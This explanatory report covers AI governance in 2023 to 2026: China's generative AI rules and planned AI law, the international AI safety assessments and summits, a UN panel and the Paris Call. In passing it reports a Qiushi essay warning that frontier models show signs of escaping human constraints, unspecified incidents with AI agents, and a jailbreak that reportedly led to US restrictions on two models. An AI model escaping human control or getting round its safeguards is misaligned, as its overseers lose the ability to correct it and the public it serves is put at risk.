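China's main rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must prevent illegal content, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The text gives equal importance to development and security. Regulators made room for development by softening an earlier draft that required training data and output to be accurate, and by exempting research and companies' internal use.

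On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Government plans had listed a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 legislative plan left it out. China is also still promoting AI through its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which aims for over 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

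Chinese leaders have also begun to talk openly about the risks of frontier AI. In July, President Xi Jinping spoke of the "staggering speed" of AI development and called for measures to prevent a loss of control. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

The strongest argument for this approach is that safety and growth can support each other, since a government that sets adoption targets has reason to prevent accidents. But local officials who want to impress Beijing may concentrate on those targets, because adoption is easier to measure than compliance with standards for controlling AI. How the new law treats research and internal use will show China's priorities better than the speeches do, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

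### Whether the expert assessments changed any decisions

It is hard to find a government decision that followed from either of the two international scientific assessments. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers at the summit moved away from existential risks. It supports the shift, arguing that more urgent problems deserve most of the attention for now. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration.

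The second edition appeared two weeks before the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported the resulting declaration. It focused on economic growth, skills and access to AI, and its commitments were voluntary. That focus was reasonable for many poorer countries, because they lack access to AI today. But the declaration set no limits on any of the risks that Bengio and colleagues had described.

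The UN panel's preliminary report reached governments more directly, because the General Assembly had requested it to inform a global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, days after the report's release, so delegates had little time to study it. They met to exchange views, not to adopt rules, and no national law or restriction is known to have resulted.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Both measures would help with the shortage of evidence that the two assessments describe. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits,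 and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Call followed a summer of incidents with AI agents that alone would have justified such promises.

The clearest influence of the *International AI Safety Report* on law is indirect. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice, and the expert report behind California's law drew on the first edition. In both cases, the report helped to shape how a law describes the risks after politicians had already decided to regulate. The most forceful decision of 2026, the US government's restriction of Fable and Mythos, reportedly began with a jailbreak that another company had found.
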